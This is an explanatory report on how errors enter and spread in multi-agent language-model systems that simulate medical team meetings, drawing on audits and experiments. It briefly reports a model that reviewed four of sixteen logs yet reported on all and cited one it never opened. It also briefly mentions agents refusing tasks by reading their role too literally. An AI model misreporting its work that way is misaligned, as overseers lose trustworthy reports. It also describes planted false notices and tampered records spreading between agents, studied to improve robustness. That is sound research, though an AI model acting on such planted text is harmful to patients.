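# How errors spread, and how they are traced, in AI systems that simulate multidisciplinary medical teams

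## How a simulated multidisciplinary team works

A simulated multidisciplinary team is a medical AI system in which several language-model agents take clinical roles, analyse the same patient's case and produce one joint answer. It copies the multidisciplinary team meeting, where hospital specialists with different expertise discuss a case and agree on a diagnosis or a plan. In cancer care, they might be a surgeon, an oncologist, a radiologist and a pathologist. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on the human meetings, most of it from oncology. Discussion often changes how doctors manage the patient, but how much depends on who attends, how complete the information is, how the meeting is led and how heavy the workload is.

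Developers want the same breadth of view at a lower cost. *MDTeamGPT* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospital consultations take a great deal of staff time and remain open to oversights and cognitive bias. Sometimes there is no time to hold one. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of acute type A aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery close to the heart, which kills up to half of patients within 48 hours without timely treatment. The paper also notes that the simulation leaves out bedside examination, review of the images, and knowledge of the patient built up over time. Most of the systems below receive only a paragraph of text about the patient, sometimes with one picture.

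### The parts

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue the text it receives, which lets it answer written questions. In this report, an *agent* is a language model with a role, instructions and a context (the text it works from). Other parts of the system use its output. The *role prompt* is the instruction that sets the role, such as "you are a cardiologist", but it adds no medical training. The agents in a team are often the same model, called several times with different role prompts.

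A *round* is one cycle of analysis, exchange and revision. A *handoff* happens when one agent's output becomes part of another agent's input. The *coordinator*, also called a meta-agent, moderator, supervisor or lead physician, is the agent that summarises the others' views or decides the final answer. Some systems use one coordinator to summarise and another to decide.

### One case, step by step

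*MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system of the same name that is the model for several later ones. One of its example cases is a three-month-old girl who coughs and struggles to breathe while feeding, and who is listless all day. Her parents have never seen her turn blue. The doctor hears a high-pitched murmur throughout each contraction of the heart, loudest at the lower left edge of the breastbone. The murmur suggests a hole between the heart's two lower chambers. An agent has to recognise this defect and then match it to one of four possible origins: a deletion at 22q11 (on chromosome 22), a deletion on chromosome 7, exposure to lithium in the womb, or exposure to retinoic acid in the womb.

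The system first chooses the expert roles. One call to the model returns the medical fields relevant to the question, and another returns those relevant to the answer options. Tang and colleagues mostly used five question experts and two option experts. For this infant, the question fields might include paediatrics and cardiology, and the option fields might include genetics.

Each question expert then writes an analysis separately, and the option experts receive these analyses in their input. This first handoff happens before any discussion. Suppose the cardiology agent mistakenly attributes the murmur to a leaking tricuspid valve. Lithium in pregnancy has a textbook link to a malformation of that valve, and the genetics agent now evaluates the lithium option with the cardiology agent's mistake in its input.

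A coordinator condenses all the analyses into one report. Each expert then votes yes or no on the report, and proposes a change if the vote is no. The coordinator rewrites the report and the experts vote again, until all approve or five attempts have passed. The published algorithm lists three inputs to a vote: the current report, the expert's field and the voting prompt. It does not list the case itself or the expert's own earlier analysis. An agent working from those inputs can judge whether the report is medically plausible, but if the report omits the murmur, the agent cannot check the report against it. If an expert still objects at the fifth attempt, the coordinator's last rewrite goes forward without another vote.

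In a final call, the model receives the question, the options and the report, and picks a letter as its answer. It does not receive the separate analyses, so an objection that the report omitted can no longer affect the outcome.

Tang and colleagues also measured what each stage added on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model scored 49% when it answered directly and 55% when it reasoned step by step. Adding the experts' analyses raised the score to 62%, and adding the shared report raised it to 65%. The review rounds, in which the agents vote, added only two more points, bringing it to 67%.

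### Who receives what, and who decides

Other systems connect the agents differently. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, a study known as MedAgentAudit, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran MedAgents and five other systems and used a separate model to label failures in the discussions. The table is based on their description of the other five.

| System | What the agents receive | Who decides |
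|---|---|---|
| MDAgents | A moderator first grades the case. Basic: one agent works alone. Intermediate: experts work in parallel, without each other's output. Advanced: sub-teams, each with a leader, work in sequence. | A final decision-maker, from the experts' analyses or the teams' reports (basic cases: the single agent) |
| MAC (Multi-Agent Conversation) | All agents have the same general medical role and receive the accumulated dialogue. | A supervisor, once it judges that there is consensus |
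| ColaCare | Doctor agents analyse separately, then each reviews a coordinator's synthesis. | A final decision-maker, from the reviews; the cycle repeats until all agree or the rounds run out |
| HealthcareAgent | Safety reviewers for ethics, emergency risk and medical error each receive a preliminary analysis. | A final decision-maker, from the analysis and the reviews |
| ReConcile | Agents analyse separately, then each receives its peers' answers and explanations. | No coordinator: a vote weighted by the agents' confidence |

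These arrangements expose a team to different mistakes. In ColaCare and MedAgents, all the agents review a single synthesis, so the coordinator's omissions and distortions affect the whole team. ReConcile has no such bottleneck, but each agent's mistakes go directly into every other agent's input. In an intermediate MDAgents case, an expert's mistake can affect the decision-maker but not the other experts.

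The systems also define "consensus" differently. In MedAgents it is approval of a text, and in MAC it is a supervisor's opinion. Li and colleagues' simulated team reaches consensus when its specialists' estimates of a risk are within 0.1 of each other, and it then reports the average. Chen and colleagues' MDTeamGPT requires every agent to choose the same option. If the agents still disagree after ten rounds, it takes the majority answer and breaks ties at random. Its lead physician also sorts each round's statements under four headings, including one for conflicts, so the summary the agents receive next has a section for disagreement.

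### Three histories behind one wrong answer

If every agent in a team finishes with the same wrong diagnosis, the final report looks much the same whether the mistake spread between agents, agents went along with a majority, or each agent made it independently.

*Error propagation* is the spread of a false claim from agent to agent through *adoption*. An agent adopts a claim when it receives it from another agent and then states it as true or relies on it. Zhu and colleagues describe a pathology case in which an agent chose the correct option, A, but misread the specimen label in the image as a "surgical clamp" and the picture as a view of an operation. Later turns built on that description, and the team unanimously chose B, which was wrong. Because the agent that introduced the error had started with the right answer, a record of first-round votes alone would not have revealed the error.

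In an *information cascade*, agents follow earlier judgements instead of their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information. For example, two agents might answer "heart attack" for a man with chest pain. A third agent notes in its own analysis that his blood pressure differs between the two arms, a sign of aortic dissection, but it also answers "heart attack" because its input includes the two earlier answers. A fourth agent does the same. The error spreads because agents copy earlier answers, even though none of them has misread the patient's findings.

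In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), three agents voted on exam questions, read a shared report and voted again. When the first vote split two to one, lone dissenters with the right answer switched to the wrong majority in 59–72% of cases, while those with a wrong answer switched to the majority in 63–78%. Whether dissenters were right made little difference to how often they switched, as one would expect if agents follow the majority, although the votes alone cannot rule out that an argument in the report persuaded them.

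A *common-cause error* is the same mistake made separately by several agents because they share a model, a prompt or an input. If a referral letter omits that a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, the surgical, anaesthetic and cardiology agents may each approve an operation without a clotting test, even if none has read another's opinion. The experiment of Nguyen and colleagues gives an idea of how common such errors are, because it recorded the agents' votes before any exchange. All three agents chose the same wrong option in 5–19% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. The figure was 8.2% for Qwen3-32B on MedQA. A single step-by-step answer from that model was wrong 17.1% of the time. If three agents erred independently at that rate, all three would be wrong on about 0.5% of questions, and they would agree on the same wrong option even less often. Part of the excess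 must come from questions that are hard for everyone, but a hard question is also a shared input.

The right repair depends on whether agents copied an error or made it independently. Correcting the first agent's false claim can stop an error that later agents took from it, but not a mistake they made on their own. Similarly, hiding the earlier votes stops a cascade but doesn't correct a faulty referral letter.

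### Do teams beat a single model?

In early tests, simulated teams scored higher than a single model working alone. Tang and colleagues reported that a team using GPT-4 averaged 86.7% over nine datasets, compared with 80.8% for a single step-by-step answer and 83.0% for *self-consistency*, which samples several answers from the same model (here five) and takes the most common. Spieser, Balapour and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, cite far larger gains, including a rise from 30.3% to 87.2% in decisions about cancer care. But they prioritized studies that reported an improvement, so their review cannot show how often a team fails to help.

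MedAgentAudit reports weaker results for teams. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the six systems with the same model answering alone, across 24 combinations of dataset and model with about 100 cases in each, for a total of 144 comparisons. The team scored higher in 57, the same in 17 and lower in 70. On a set of radiology images, all six teams using Gemini-3-Flash scored 72–79%, against 69% for the model alone. On questions about research abstracts, all six using GPT-5.2 scored 67–72%, against 77% for the model alone. HealthcareAgent scored lower than the single model in 18 of its 24 comparisons. With about 100 cases, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance, so the overall count is more informative than any one comparison, and it does not support a general advantage for teams.

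These comparisons also ignore how much computation each method uses. A team calls the model many times, and repeated sampling raises accuracy even without discussion. A fair test of discussion is therefore compute-matched, meaning that both sides use the same number of *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. Nguyen and colleagues came closest to such a test of a MedAgents-style team by comparing a nine-call consultation with five-sample self-consistency. On MedQA, the consultation was 0.9 to 4.4 points less accurate across the three models, though the gap for the strongest model could be chance. On a Vietnamese question set, the two methods did equally well. The team had the advantage of more tokens on both sets, using 1.4 to 1.7 times as many on MedQA and roughly twice as many on the Vietnamese set. In every case, a majority vote of the three answers given before the exchange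 came within 1.2 points of the final answer's accuracy. The three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones might behave differently.

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested a three-specialist panel called CAMP on clinical prediction from patients' notes, using Llama-3.1-70B. Self-consistency used about 19,000 tokens per note and barely improved on a single agent, while structured teams did clearly better with 17,000 to 20,000. CAMP scored highest, with an F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 87.5 using 15,500 tokens, but simple majority voting reached 85.8 with only 6,300. The paper attributes self-consistency's weak results to drawing all its samples from one prompt. If that is right, much of a team's benefit may come from prompting the model in different ways, and rather little from the discussion afterwards.

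*AI Consilium* evaluates full written opinions rather than multiple-choice exam answers. Bokov and colleagues had eight models each write separate specialist opinions and then a team report for 190 difficult published cases. One of the eight, GPT-OSS-120B, was calibrated on physicians' ratings and then scored all eight models' output, including its own, from 0 to 3 on each criterion. The team report scored higher than the leading specialist's opinion on every criterion they shared, by 0.52 points for setting priorities among the patient's problems, 0.38 for factual grounding, and only 0.11 for the quality of the final conclusion. The scoring model also agreed least with physicians on that last criterion. The team reports seem better organised, but it is much less clear whether their diagnoses are more often right.

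The comparison was also not matched for compute, and the paper lists this as a limitation. The team process used more calls, context and tokens than a single opinion, averaging 107,000 to 133,000 tokens per case, so the gain could come as easily from the extra sampling or review as from interaction. Further rounds brought no visible benefit. Reports that finished after one round averaged 2.53, and those that took three or more averaged 2.44.

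The evidence from real patient records is more limited. Li and colleagues used GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 to predict neurological complications after surgery for aortic dissection, comparing a simulated team with a single surgeon agent that had the same information. The team did not rank patients by risk significantly better than the single agent, either in the retrospective records or in a later group of 120 patients. Only 19 of those 120 had a complication, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

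One large gain from using several agents comes from dividing separate tasks among them. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, gave a system batches of 5 to 80 tasks, such as finding a record, extracting a value or working out a dose. When a single agent handled the whole batch, accuracy fell from 73.1% at 5 tasks to 16.6% at 80. When an orchestrating agent gave each task to its own worker, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3% over the same range, with up to 65 times fewer tokens. Each worker had a short context and a single task, and the workers did not need to agree about the same patient. The result therefore supports dividing up a long list of tasks, but it does not show whether several agents should confer over one diagnosis.

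## Where the first error enters

To find where false claims first enter the system, Zhu and colleagues ran their failure-labelling model, the auditor, at fixed steps of each case. Four of its labels concern the start of the work: an agent misreads the record or image, an agent answers without using the input, the system recruits the wrong specialists, or a specialist role produces only generic text. A case counts once towards a failure's rate if that failure occurs anywhere in it, even if the team's final answer is right.

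The rates cover only 12,451 of the study's 14,400 cases, mainly because MDAgents graded about 1,900 cases as basic and gave each one to a single agent. The rate for wrong specialists covers only the 2,871 cases in which MDAgents or MedAgents chose the roles to suit the question. The first three datasets in the table are text (exam questions in MedQA and MedXpertQA, research abstracts in PubMedQA). PathVQA contains questions about pathology pictures, and VQA-RAD and SLAKE contain questions about X-rays and scans.

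| Dataset | Input misread (%) | Input ignored (%) | Wrong specialists (%) | Generic specialist text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 3.49 | 5.72 | 13.79 | 39.29 |
| PubMedQA | 3.51 | 0.00 | 16.41 | 61.43 |
| MedXpertQA | 8.17 | 0.24 | 14.86 | 37.39 |
| PathVQA | 27.17 | 16.26 | 78.69 | 46.98 |
| VQA-RAD | 36.14 | 3.82 | 7.43 | 35.55 |
| SLAKE | 23.02 | 1.84 | 2.46 | 34.33 |
| All | 16.63 (2,071 of 12,451) | 4.59 (571 of 12,451) | 22.71 (652 of 2,871) | 42.73 (5,320 of 12,451) |

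### Misreading the record or the image

An agent misreads its input when it reports something that the record or image does not support. It may describe a lesion that is not there, miss a real one, confuse two structures, or take a physical sign to mean its opposite. This happened in 16.63% of cases overall, with a rate of about 5% in text cases and 29% in image cases. The rate was highest in VQA-RAD, at 36.14% (729 of 2,017). An agent working from an image has to put the evidence into words itself and can get them wrong, whereas an agent working from text can copy its evidence. In one PubMedQA case, for example, an agent repeated the correlations printed in the abstract, and every claim it made had a source there.

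Misreading rates on the image questions varied widely by model. Gemini-3-Flash misread something in 8.35% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 15.14%, GLM-4.6V in 33.82%, and Qwen-3VL, a small model with eight billion parameters, in 58.05%. Current models are stronger than these four and may well misread less. The rates are approximate, since clinicians disagreed with 9 of the 40 labels of this kind they checked.

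Adding agents gives a team more chances to misread an image. In HealthcareAgent, one agent makes the preliminary analysis, and with Qwen-3VL it misread 43 of the 100 VQA-RAD images. In ReConcile, three agents using the same model read the same images separately. Their readings were wrong 48% of the time, and 70 of the 100 cases contained at least one false observation. If the agents' mistakes had been independent, about 86 cases would have contained one. The mistakes were therefore clustered, with two or three agents misreading some of the same images. Another agent's reading is least likely to expose these shared mistakes, known as common-cause errors.

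### A right answer with a false description

In the pathology case described earlier, an agent in MAC, running on Qwen-3VL, chose the right option but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The case comes from PathVQA, and the question was whether the picture shows the petrous portion of the temporal bone, the dense part of the skull around the inner ear. It does, so the right option was A.

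The picture showed a dissection after death, labelled with a white rectangle. The agent called it a "surgical exposure", misdescribing a labelled specimen as an operation in progress. No agent corrected this description in the later discussion, and the team unanimously chose B.

The agent had chosen the right answer, A, but its description was wrong. In MAC, the other agents receive both the answer and the description. An agent that accepts the description will think the scene is from an operating theatre, and may no longer think A is the best answer.

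An early response can therefore give the correct answer and still contain an error that later misleads the team. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to compare each finding an agent states with the original material before considering the agent's conclusion. Their account of this case is an interpretation, because the auditor observed the run without changing it. Nobody knows whether the team would have stayed with A if the first agent had recognised the label.

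### Answering without the input

An agent can also skip the evidence altogether. The auditor found this in 4.59% of cases overall and in 16.26% of PathVQA cases (334 of 2,054). The auditor's label for this error also covers answers that evade the question, which may be why MedQA, a text dataset, has the next highest rate.

One PathVQA question is about amyloid, a deposit of misfolded protein that pathologists identify with a dye called Congo red. A diagram shows bundles of fibrils in pink and a separate twisted element in green, called the P component. The question is whether the P component gives amyloid its characteristic staining. An agent in MedAgents, running on GLM-4.6V, answered yes, explaining that amyloid fibrils have a pleated-sheet structure. It did not mention the diagram's arrows, box or green element, and it hedged with the words "including p-component, if referenced here".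 The team unanimously agreed on the wrong answer.

This error is harder to catch than the imaginary clamp. The agent's statements about amyloid fibrils are true, so another agent that checked them against medical knowledge would find nothing to correct. But the explanation would have been the same for any amyloid picture, and a reviewer has to ask which feature of this picture supports the answer to notice that.

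Newer models can also report on material they have not read, at least outside medicine. In a software task from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the work of a team of sixteen. It checked four of the sixteen logs but reported on all of them, and it cited one it had not opened. The clinical equivalent would be an agent that opens four of a patient's sixteen scans and reports all sixteen as normal.

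### Recruiting the wrong specialists

Some systems choose new experts for each case, and a poor choice can leave out the specialty that the question needs. MedAgents, again running on GLM-4.6V, made this mistake when asked whether a microscope slide of the cervix showed squamous metaplasia, a change in which one type of lining cell replaces another. Pathologists judge this from the shape and arrangement of cells, but the system recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon. Two of the three wrongly answered no, and so did the team.

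The auditor accepts teams that lack the ideal specialist. For example, it accepted a team without a psychiatrist for a MedQA question about a psychological defence mechanism, because the question was within the scope of general medicine. Even by this fairly lenient standard, 22.71% of role assignments failed. More than half of the failures were in PathVQA, where 373 of 474 assignments (78.69%) did not match the task. The failure rates on the two radiology datasets were 7.43% and 2.46%. The recruiting step may tend to choose a radiologist whenever a question includes an image, which would explain these differences.

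MedAgents assembled a mismatched team for 80% to 89% of PathVQA cases with each of the four models, even though the models differed sevenfold in how often they misread images. The weakness seems to lie in how the system recruits rather than in the model, and a developer could probably fix much of it by giving the recruiting step the image type.

It is less clear how much the mismatch reduces accuracy, since the title "pathologist" can at most direct the model's attention. Across the four models, MedAgents answered 285 of 395 PathVQA questions correctly. The same models working alone got 301 right, and MAC, which has no specialist roles, got 297. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the systems also differ in other ways. The mismatch does mislead readers of the transcript, because specialists from three named fields appear to have examined a slide that none of them would normally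 interpret.

### Specialists in name only

Sometimes an agent has a suitable role, but its text shows no specialist knowledge. The auditor labelled this "failure to activate specialist knowledge" and found it in 42.73% of cases. One question asked whether a nodular tumour was bloody. An internal medicine agent in ColaCare answered yes because the specimen looked "reddish" and "moist". It did not consider whether there had been bleeding into the tissue or how many blood vessels the tumour had. The team's final answer was also yes, which was wrong.

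Another internal medicine agent, in MedAgents with GPT-5.2, did much better with a knee that had become painful and swollen hours after a steroid injection. It argued against infection, gout and a related crystal disease, based on the six-hour onset, the white cell count in the joint fluid, the negative test for bacteria and the mixture of crystals. It concluded that the injection itself had irritated the joint, and recommended ice and ibuprofen, which was correct. Another agent can check each step of that argument against the record. It can check very little in an opinion based on "reddish" and "moist", even though that opinion also counts as a specialist's.

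The label also covers agents that refuse a task because they take their title too literally. A refusal is easier to notice than generic text, which looks like a contribution to the discussion.

A case counts toward the 42.73% if even one reply is weak, and some systems produce six or more replies per case. Of the individual replies the auditor checked, 17.73% failed. The systems are also not strictly comparable. HealthcareAgent had the highest rate, at 91.44% of cases, but much of what the auditor judged there came from its safety reviewers. MAC and ReConcile had the lowest rates, at 15.28% and 17.49%, but their agents have no specialist roles to be judged against.

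### A biased prompt

The instructions that create a role can introduce an error. *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses* (Hassan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a simulated consultation rather than a team meeting. A doctor agent questions a patient agent, requests results from a measurement agent, and can discuss the case with a specialist agent before giving a diagnosis. All four agents run on GPT-4.1.

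The researchers then added a bias, mainly to the doctor agent's prompt. They wrote 22 prompts for cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement such as settling on a diagnosis too early, and 11 for implicit biases about patients' characteristics, such as race, age or weight. For recency bias, for example, they told the doctor agent that a similar patient had recently turned out to have cancer, and that this affects how it interacts with the current patient. With an unbiased baseline, this made 34 conditions. They ran each on 25 MedQA cases and 25 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, for a total of 1,700 encounters.

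Accuracy was below the baseline with all 33 biased prompts, on both sets of cases. The paper gives the largest losses as 32% for cognitive biases and 24% for implicit ones, but these figures are percentage points. The prompt for premature closure, the habit of settling too early, reduced accuracy on MedQA from 80% to 48%, a relative loss of 40%. The race prompt reduced it from 80% to 56%. On the journal's cases, the weight prompt reduced accuracy from 52% to 28%, also a loss of 24 points but a relative loss of 46%.

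With 25 cases per condition, the fall from 80% to 48% is a fall from 20 correct diagnoses to 12. This is the largest fall in 66 comparisons, so it is likely to be an overestimate. All the comparisons on each set share one baseline of 25 cases, so an unusually high baseline score would make every prompt tested on that set look harmful. The study gives reasonable evidence that a biased instruction can make diagnoses less accurate even when a specialist agent is available, but its ranking of the biases is unreliable. Because the prompts state each bias outright, the results cannot show how often agents are biased without such an instruction.

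With the premature-closure prompt, the doctor agent ordered slightly more tests on MedQA than at baseline (0.56 per case against 0.48) and considered slightly more diagnoses (6.20 against 5.88). A reviewer who relied on those counts to detect a rushed diagnosis would have seen nothing unusual.

### When the record itself is wrong

An agent that reads its input carefully and reasons like a specialist can still be wrong if the record is wrong or incomplete. Developers introduce some of the gaps when they prepare the data. In *AgentRx*, Al Jorf and Shamout (2026) used real intensive-care records to predict which patients would die in hospital. To fit a model's context, they shortened any series of more than 500 time steps to the first 100 and the last 400. This is a sensible compromise, but if a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers within the omitted steps, the agents have no record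 of it.

In one of the multi-agent designs tested, each agent reads a single kind of data, such as the vital signs, the chest X-ray or the radiology reports, and the system averages the agents' risk estimates. Single agents that received all the data predicted better than simple teams like this, and their stated risks were closer to the true frequencies. This is possibly because an agent with all the data can detect when the X-ray and the vital signs disagree, whereas averaging blends the two estimates.

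A record may also contain a model's own earlier guesses. *RealICU* (2026) tested agents on long intensive-care records. One agent stored "insights" about each patient as it worked. It kept about six hypotheses per patient, and these pushed it towards emergency treatment even when the current evidence was weak. With Qwen3-235B as the model, its top five recommendations included a suitable action 52.6% of the time with the stored insights and 60.1% without them. This agent worked alone, but in a team that shared its notes, every agent would start from the same guesses.

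*When Teamwork Fails* (2026) tested several multi-agent designs on predicting death in intensive care from mixed types of data, and found that predictions became disproportionately sensitive to changes in the input as the designs became more complex. This is evidence against the assumption that extra agents make a system more robust to faulty input because each has a chance to notice the error. The finding applies to one kind of prediction and to *zero-shot* use, in which the model gets no worked examples of the task.

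False text in a shared patient record, whether introduced by accident or by tampering, reaches every agent at once. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) point out in *The Model Knows Better* that this leaves no agent with clean input. Cross-checking depends on differences between agents. If one agent misreads a scan, another that has read it correctly can object, and a majority can outvote the mistake. When all the agents work from the same false statement, their accounts agree and the error passes the check. Adding more agents gives no protection, because they read the same text.

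Checking the text separately against the patient's findings works better. When Sakib and colleagues asked a model to do this with false text it had followed, the model rejected the text in 84–89% of cases. The model could usually recognise the problem, but had not done so while answering the main question. This check needs sound findings to compare with. If the false item is itself a finding, such as another patient's misfiled potassium result, the rest of the record may contain nothing that contradicts it.

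## How an error passes from one agent to the next

A common way to estimate how errors build up along a sequence of agents is to multiply their accuracies. In *Beyond Single Systems*, Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) imagine five radiology agents that work one after another, each right 95% of the time. The whole workflow is then right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

The calculation makes three assumptions that usually fail in a simulated team: the agents' errors are independent, no agent corrects an earlier agent's error, and every step must be right for the final answer to be right.

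### Three assumptions behind the 77%

Errors are independent if a mistake by one agent makes the others no more or less likely to go wrong on the same case. If each of five agents errs on 5% of cases, the share of cases without any error can range from 75% (no two agents ever err on the same case) to 95% (they all err on the same ones). The 77% figure assumes independence and is near the bottom of that range. Agents that share a model and a patient record tend to fail on the same cases, which raises the share of cases without error. But this also makes errors harder to catch, because an agent that might have corrected a mistake is likely to make it too. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which discusses the same formula for long outputs from a single model, calls it an "intuition pump" rather than a precise bound.

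The final result is much more likely to be right when agents correct the errors they receive. Suppose each agent still spoils a correct input 5% of the time but repairs a wrong one half the time. After five steps the result is right in 91% of cases, and adding more steps barely lowers that figure.

Some steps also matter more than others. In one of Salehi and colleagues' examples, one agent reads a CT scan of a patient with lung cancer, another reads a PET scan, a third adds blood tests and history, a fourth works out the stage, and a fifth recommends treatment. The CT agent reports three suspicious lymph nodes. The PET agent finds little activity in one of them and also reports a deposit in a vertebra. Distant spread like this makes the cancer stage IV whatever the nodes show, so a mistake about the less active node would not change the stage. A mistake about the vertebra could change the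 stage and the treatment, because a patient without distant spread may be eligible for treatment aimed at a cure.

*GeneGenie*, a system that answers questions about genes, matches the calculation's assumptions more closely. Each of its five steps relies on the one before, so if an early step extracts the wrong name from the question, a later step misclassifies the gene. The system still scored higher than the same models did without its tools.

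The assumption that a single mistake decides the outcome fits teams that work in parallel least. If three experts are each right 95% of the time, err independently and decide by majority, the team is right 99.3% of the time. Shared errors make the real figure lower, but two experts who are right can still outvote one who is wrong.

The calculation also lacks a comparison with a single model doing all five jobs, which can go wrong at each of them too. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested a system for acute stroke with six language models. On average, the multi-agent version invented content in 20.6% of its outputs and left out relevant content in 24.5%, compared with 33.6% and 38.5% for the model alone. Dividing the work among agents therefore doesn't have to multiply errors. How far an error spreads depends on what each agent does with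 the text it receives.

### Repeating a claim and relying on it

An agent can repeat a false claim without accepting it, so Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count only cases where an agent adopts the claim. An agent can also rely on a claim without mentioning it. One can test for this by checking whether the agent would reach the same conclusion if the input omitted the claim or stated the opposite.

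In the case of the infant with the heart murmur, the cardiology agent wrongly attributes the murmur to a leaking tricuspid valve. If the genetics agent then writes "the tricuspid defect suggests lithium exposure", it has adopted the error openly. If it chooses lithium without mentioning the tricuspid defect, but would have chosen something else without the cardiology agent's message, it has adopted the error silently. If it writes "cardiology reports a tricuspid leak, but the murmur fits a hole between the ventricles better", it has not adopted the error, even though the false claim appears in its output.

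A study that counts mentions of an error can therefore report that the error spread when it did not. This happened in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026). Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A judging model counted how many of six facts each output contradicted. The average share of facts contradicted was 0.289 when the agents exchanged nothing and 0.554 when each received the others' full output. Rodrigues took the increase as a sign that the error was spreading through the team.

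Rodrigues later had three other models relabel the saved outputs, separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. The increase disappeared, with a difference in asserted errors of −0.02 (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004). The other two agents had produced 50 outputs after receiving the booking agent's text. They attributed the wrong destination to another source in 49 of these outputs and asserted it in none. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim.

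These agents had instructions to flag discrepancies, which must have helped. No human has yet checked the labels. Some agents may still have adopted the error, since 2 of 40 outputs from agents running on a Llama model asserted the wrong destination. But the result suggests that agents can repeat an error throughout a transcript without accepting it. For example, if every message in a case discussion mentions the same wrong potassium value, the agents may all be disputing it.

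### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues treat a team as a network, with an arrow from agent j to agent i if j's output enters i's input. They follow one false claim at a time. The probability that agent i has adopted it at round t is sᵢ(t), and it changes from one round to the next as follows:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))]

The first term describes an agent that already holds the claim. The decay rate, δ, is the chance that the agent drops the claim before the next round because it forgets it, corrects itself or checks it against an outside source.

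The second term describes an agent that does not yet hold the claim. Here β is the chance that the output of one carrier (an agent that holds the claim) leads this agent to adopt it, and 1 − β is the chance that it does not. The product ∏, taken over all the agents whose output this agent receives, is the chance that none of them leads it to adopt the claim. One minus that product is the chance that at least one does.

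In a test with five fully connected agents, Xie and colleagues estimated β, the chance that a recipient adopts a claim from one carrier, at 0.37. The chance rises to 1 − 0.63², or about 0.60, with two carriers and to 1 − 0.63³, or about 0.75, with three. Each further carrier adds less, but the chance that the recipient does not adopt the claim soon becomes small.

The same team had an estimated δ of 0.025. If one of its five agents starts with the claim, the equation gives an expected 49% of agents carrying it after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three. The share grows because each agent that adopts the claim passes it to the other four in the next round.

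The equation also gives a condition for early growth. When very few agents hold the claim, the product is close to a simple sum, and the whole team's probabilities follow s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t). Here s(t) lists the agents' probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent receives another's output and a 0 elsewhere. Over many rounds, each round multiplies the claim's reach by about (1 − δ) + βρ(A). This exceeds one, and the claim spreads, if

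βρ(A) > δ

The quantity ρ(A) is the *spectral radius* of the table, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. It measures how strongly the connections multiply what passes through them. In a fully connected team of five it is 4, because each agent's output reaches four others. In a star, where four workers exchange messages only with a central agent, it is 2. For the fully connected team above, βρ(A) is 1.48 and δ is 0.025, so agents would have to drop the claim about sixty times as often to stop its early growth.

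### How far a planted claim spread

Xie and colleagues measured how an error spread through teams of agents built with six widely used software frameworks. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and counted the agents that used or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the spread.

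How fast the claim spread depended on how the agents were connected. In chains, it moved one agent at a time. In stars, it spread to all the workers at once after the central agent had adopted it, and in group chats it reached everyone within three steps.

Full spread in five frameworks is better read as a sign of how far the connections between agents let the notice travel when the first agent keeps repeating it. The figures do not give the rate at which a medical team would adopt a misread X-ray, because the tasks were not clinical and the agents had roles such as product manager, coder and reviewer. The researchers also planted the notice in one agent's instructions, which an agent normally follows without question and receives again each time it acts. A mistaken finding in a colleague's message has less authority, and an agent that has the patient's record can check the finding against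 it.

Which agent received the notice made a large difference. In the two star-shaped frameworks, Xie and colleagues planted it with either the central agent (the hub) or one of the workers.

| Framework | Adoption from the hub | Adoption from a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

The hub's output goes to every worker, while a worker's error can reach the others only if the hub adopts it and passes it on. But the worker figures are surprisingly low. These teams had four agents, so a worker that adopted its own planted notice would already make up 25% of the team. Either the workers often failed to use the notice, or the count excludes them. If they often failed to use it, the gap between the hub and worker figures partly reflects how often the error started to spread at all.

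Even with that doubt, the result clearly applies to medical teams. In MedAgents and ColaCare, the coordinator is the hub because all the agents review its synthesis. If a developer can check only one text in each round against the patient's record, it should be that synthesis.

A claim also takes more work to remove the longer it stays in the discussion. When Xie and colleagues intervened after two, four and six steps, the agents had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated text. A longer delay almost inevitably leaves more text to correct, so these figures don't show that a late correction is more likely to fail.

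*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs, mostly of general-purpose agent systems, and found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its first symptom. In the most common path, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, and the team then acted on it. In one collection of runs, fabricated facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps, and misread observations after a median of 8.5. Only ten runs involved misread observations, but the difference is worrying for medical teams that work from images, because misreading is common in that work.

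### Where the model fits poorly

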